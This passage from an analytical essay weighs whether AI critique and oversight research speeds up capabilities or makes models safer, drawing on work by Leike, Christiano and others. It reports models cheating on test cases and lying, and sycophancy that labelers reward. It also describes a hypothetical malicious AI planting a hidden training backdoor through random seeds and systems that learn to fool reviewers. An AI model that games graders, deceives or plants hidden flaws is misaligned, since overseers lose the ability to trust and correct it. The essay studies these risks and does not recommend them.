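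The correlations show only that a model's own score on these questions mostly measures its general ability, as one would expect of difficult exams. An oversight experiment can use the same questions to test whether a person who doesn't know the answer judges better with help. Neither test measures critiques, and a correlation across models can't show that an oversight method made any of them stronger. Still, the warning applies to critique research that reports better answers from the trained model but never tests a human judge.

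The planted-flaw tests that Leike recommends in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* avoid this confusion. Researchers can keep the labelers and the model the same and change only the kind of help, so an improvement can't come from a stronger model.

The sycophancy result complicates the case against oversight because more capable models were more sycophantic. Human labelers can reward flattery, and if critiques made them less likely to do so, critiques could fix a fault that scaling up had not.

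*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* raises a related objection to OpenAI's plan to build AI systems that do alignment research. It argues that such a system would have to be better at alignment than at capabilities research, or OpenAI would have to restrict it to alignment work. Otherwise, commercial incentives would lead companies to use it to speed up everything. Leike had raised a version of this objection, noting that most daily alignment work is ordinary machine learning, such as writing code, training models and looking at plots.

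Leike replied that researchers will automate machine learning as soon as they can, whatever alignment teams do. He also argued that automation would let a company improve its safety methods by giving them more computing power, and that requesting this is easier than asking colleagues to stop work they find exciting. This shows how a company could put safety first, but not that it would. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* calls his response confusing and asks any company that intends to restrict such a tool to alignment work to say so.

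### How much acceleration?

The best-developed dispute about the size of such an effect concerns RLHF itself. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defended his work on the method between 2017 and 2020 against the charge that it had done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka argued in the comments that ChatGPT had about the same effect as $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success.

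Christiano thought RLHF had made only a modest difference to ChatGPT, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect. He attributed ChatGPT's impact to its ease of use and to the public not having noticed how much language models had improved. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence that RLHF was important, because it behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. But he was relying on someone else's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF.

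Part of the disagreement disappeared when Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. An extra $10 billion would then be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano estimated that artificial general intelligence would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

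These are informal guesses about a product, and they don't transfer easily to critics. A critique that makes labelers somewhat more accurate can explain only part of what RLHF achieves. But a critic that grades answers without labelers lets a developer use reinforcement learning on far more tasks. The 2023 guesses were not meant to estimate that effect.

### The case that better grading makes models safer

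Better grading can also make a model safer. If critiques help labelers notice the flaw in the "/safedir" function, the model trained on their ratings becomes safer as well as better at programming.

One kind of improvement can still happen without the other. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and reviewers mistakenly approve 10 of its 40 wrong answers. A stronger model gets 80 right, but reviewers approve 15 of its 20 wrong answers, so more errors reach users. Accuracy alone would not show this, so evidence for a safety gain has to include the errors that people fail to catch.

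Leike argues more broadly that evaluation is usually easier than generation. His examples include comparing smartphones, judging employees and checking solutions to logic puzzles. If he is right, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI that has to produce the work, and developers can extend supervision to harder tasks. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike applies the claim to academic research, including alignment research, but says that nobody yet knows how well the proposed oversight methods work.

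His most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. That figure is less impressive given that two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right.

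Leike acknowledges exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test what is in the pills, and the market is full of poor products. He also doubts that reviewing code is always easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run the code for fear that it might be malicious. Such a reviewer might do better to rewrite the program from scratch.

Alignment proposals may be another exception. Critics of OpenAI's plan object that training a system to write proposals that impress reviewers also teaches it to fool them. Leike accepts that optimizing for any such measure can eventually produce research that "looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed." In his example, a malicious AI plants a hidden weakness in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who doesn't know this trick would see nothing wrong with the code.

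The share of accepted proposals that are good depends heavily on the reviewer's mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals, 10 are good. A reviewer accepts 9 of the good ones and 2 percent of the bad ones, or about 20, so 31 percent of the accepted proposals are good. If a critic helps the reviewer cut the number of bad proposals accepted from 20 to 2, the share rises to 82 percent. But if further training teaches the system to get a fifth of its bad proposals past both reviewer and critic, 198 bad ones are accepted and the share falls to 4 percent.

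Leike claims only that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at writing them. He doesn't expect unaided people to reject every bad proposal. He adds that if evaluation were no easier than generation, human researchers would struggle too, because they couldn't recognize a colleague's solution. That is a fair point about human research, but AI proposals may be harder to judge because, unlike a colleague's, they can come from a model trained over thousands of rounds to win the reviewer's approval.

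Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these views in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He is most hopeful about research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and would use it to help automate the more conceptual work safely. This fits the evidence on critiques, which are most useful when the reader can test their claims. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is more cautious in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), stressing how hard it is for people to oversee systems smarter than themselves when the right answer isn't known.

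In a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports worrying behavior in some early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on the test cases meant to check its code, and o3 lied a lot. One would expect a model to cheat on tests when training rewards passing them and the grader can't tell a real solution from a trick. These cases support the argument for better graders, though a model could also learn to trick a critic.

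### Whether the methods would have come anyway

Oversight researchers deserve less blame for any acceleration, and less credit for any safety gain, if others would soon have developed the same methods. The 2022 summarization paper cites several related efforts in which models wrote out their reasoning to improve their answers to math word problems, repaired security flaws in code, or judged simple debates.

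More direct evidence in the paper comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's general instruction-following model, which Saunders and colleagues also asked to critique summaries. Its critiques were less helpful than those of the specially trained model, but the researchers found them surprisingly good for a model with no training on the task. Anyone with access to a similar model could have asked it for critiques, as Self-Refine did the next year with no oversight experiment to build on. But InstructGPT was trained with RLHF, so it doesn't show what would have happened without earlier alignment research.

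Christiano had expected debate and related methods to start working on models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most follow-up work to RLHF only became practical with later models. He thinks the strongest argument that the work had little impact is that researchers "could have just waited until people would do it anyway."

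Habryka wanted stronger evidence that RLHF would have arrived regardless. Christiano had argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had made the case for it. Habryka would have found adoption by organizations without such connections more persuasive.

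By that standard, DeepSeek's proof verifier is good evidence that developers had reasons besides safety to build critics, since proofs need grading anyway. The verifier's paper doesn't cite CriticGPT, but CriticGPT may still have influenced it, because it came out more than a year earlier and ideas also spread through blog posts, conversations and other papers.

A citation can mislead too. It shows that the authors knew of a work by the time they finished writing. But they may have found it after designing their method, or cited it only to point out a difference, as Lan and colleagues did with CriticGPT. Better evidence comes from authors who say what they took from earlier work, or from people who worked on both projects.

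The clearest line of influence is within OpenAI. The 2022 study, which Leike co-wrote, describes its experiments as preparation for a two-step version of the recursive reward modeling that Leike and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Rai Pokorny, credited in the study for feedback, became the second author of the CriticGPT paper. Trębacz, who also co-wrote that paper, then drew on CriticGPT for the Codex reviewer.

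The other documented link, from Anthropic's Constitutional AI to Gemini 2.5, concerns Google's fine-tuning data, not its critic. The clearest documented influence of OpenAI's critique research is therefore on a tool whose comments engineers read. No comparable record connects that research to the critics that DeepSeek and Google used in training.
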